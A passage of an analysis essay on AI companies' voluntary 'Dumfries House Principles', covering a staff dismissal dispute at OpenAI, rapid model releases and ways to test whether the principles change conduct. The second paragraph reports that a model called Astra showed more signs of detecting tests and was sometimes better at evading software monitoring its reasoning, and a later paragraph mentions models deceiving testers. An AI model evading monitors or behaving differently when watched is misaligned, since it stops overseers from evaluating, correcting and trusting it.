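A dispute at OpenAI showed how delicate such access can be. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, one of them said they were told the problem was how they communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but staff who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less.

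Meanwhile the companies continued to release models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it behind Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. But it also reported, in a safety document quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading software that monitored its reasoning.

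Hassabis said at the Palace that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right", and that safety and security research needed about ten times the resources and talent. Four releases in seven weeks seem hard to reconcile with his call for time, although releasing several versions of a finished model is less worrying than rushing to train a much stronger one. That pace is also what one would expect from a company whose chair wants a slower race but whose rivals have not slowed down.

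The releases and pauses described here all came before Ditchley published the principles on 4 December, so they can't show whether the principles work. The private drafting, which began in September, might have influenced someone, but the companies were also responding to Amodei's essay, the White House, their own incidents and one another. Even Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run came four days before the principles appeared, and Anthropic published its own explanation for it.

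It will still be hard to tell later whether the principles changed what companies do. Researchers could compare companies that adopted them with companies that did not, as the researchers King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. But careful companies may be more likely to adopt the principles, so adopters could look better even if the principles had no effect. A fair comparison would have to track each company's conduct before and after it joined, and nobody can start one without knowing which companies have joined.

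### How to tell whether it works

Reports still disagree about whether any company signed. KBY Technologies cites AI Weekly, whose royal sources described the companies' involvement as "voluntary support" and not formal endorsement. Ditchley could settle the matter by publishing a list of signatories, as the British government did after Seoul. That would be a good start, but the signatories should have the authority to commit their companies. Support from professional bodies and charities would mean much less, since they have nothing to give up.

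Each signatory could then publish a yearly report on every principle. These reports would be useful mainly for the failures they disclosed. Critics could use figures on how often a company's models had deceived testers, how much water its data centres had used and how many complaints residents had made. A report that listed only good deeds would not show whether the company was following the principles. If no company has published a report by December 2027, a year after the launch, it will be reasonable to conclude that the principles have not become part of how these companies operate.

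KBY Technologies suggests watching for the principles' wording in companies' own policies. This is a weak test because a company can copy a phrase without changing what it does. A delayed release would be much better evidence of the principles' influence, especially if the company cited them at the time, lost money by waiting and had no legal or technical reason to wait. One such case would not prove that the principles caused the delay, since a company might cite them to make an earlier decision look nobler. Several cases, at companies that had not behaved this way before, would be hard to explain without the principles' influence.

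The principles could also enter the law. European Union consumer law can treat breaking a code of conduct as misleading, but only if the company has told customers that it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. Most of the ten headings would fail that test. A British bill or regulator's guidance that turned one of them into a specific duty would be a real achievement for the initiative.

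Burnham's planned G20 agreement is the most ambitious possibility. The Associated Press reported that he hopes leaders will endorse it in Manchester in November 2027, though according to Thesis9 he has also warned that waiting until then would be too slow. Words like "transparent" and "accountable" in the final text would not show the King's influence, because they were already in the AI principles the G20 endorsed in 2019. A distinctive phrase such as "prudence at the frontier" would be better evidence, especially if the agreement attached a duty to it.

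Scotland may provide a quicker test. Any company planning a large data centre there could delay its application until it had consulted nearby residents, and say it was following the Dumfries House Principles. This would need no treaty or new law, and the campaigners who wrote on Prestwick beach would know whether it had happened.
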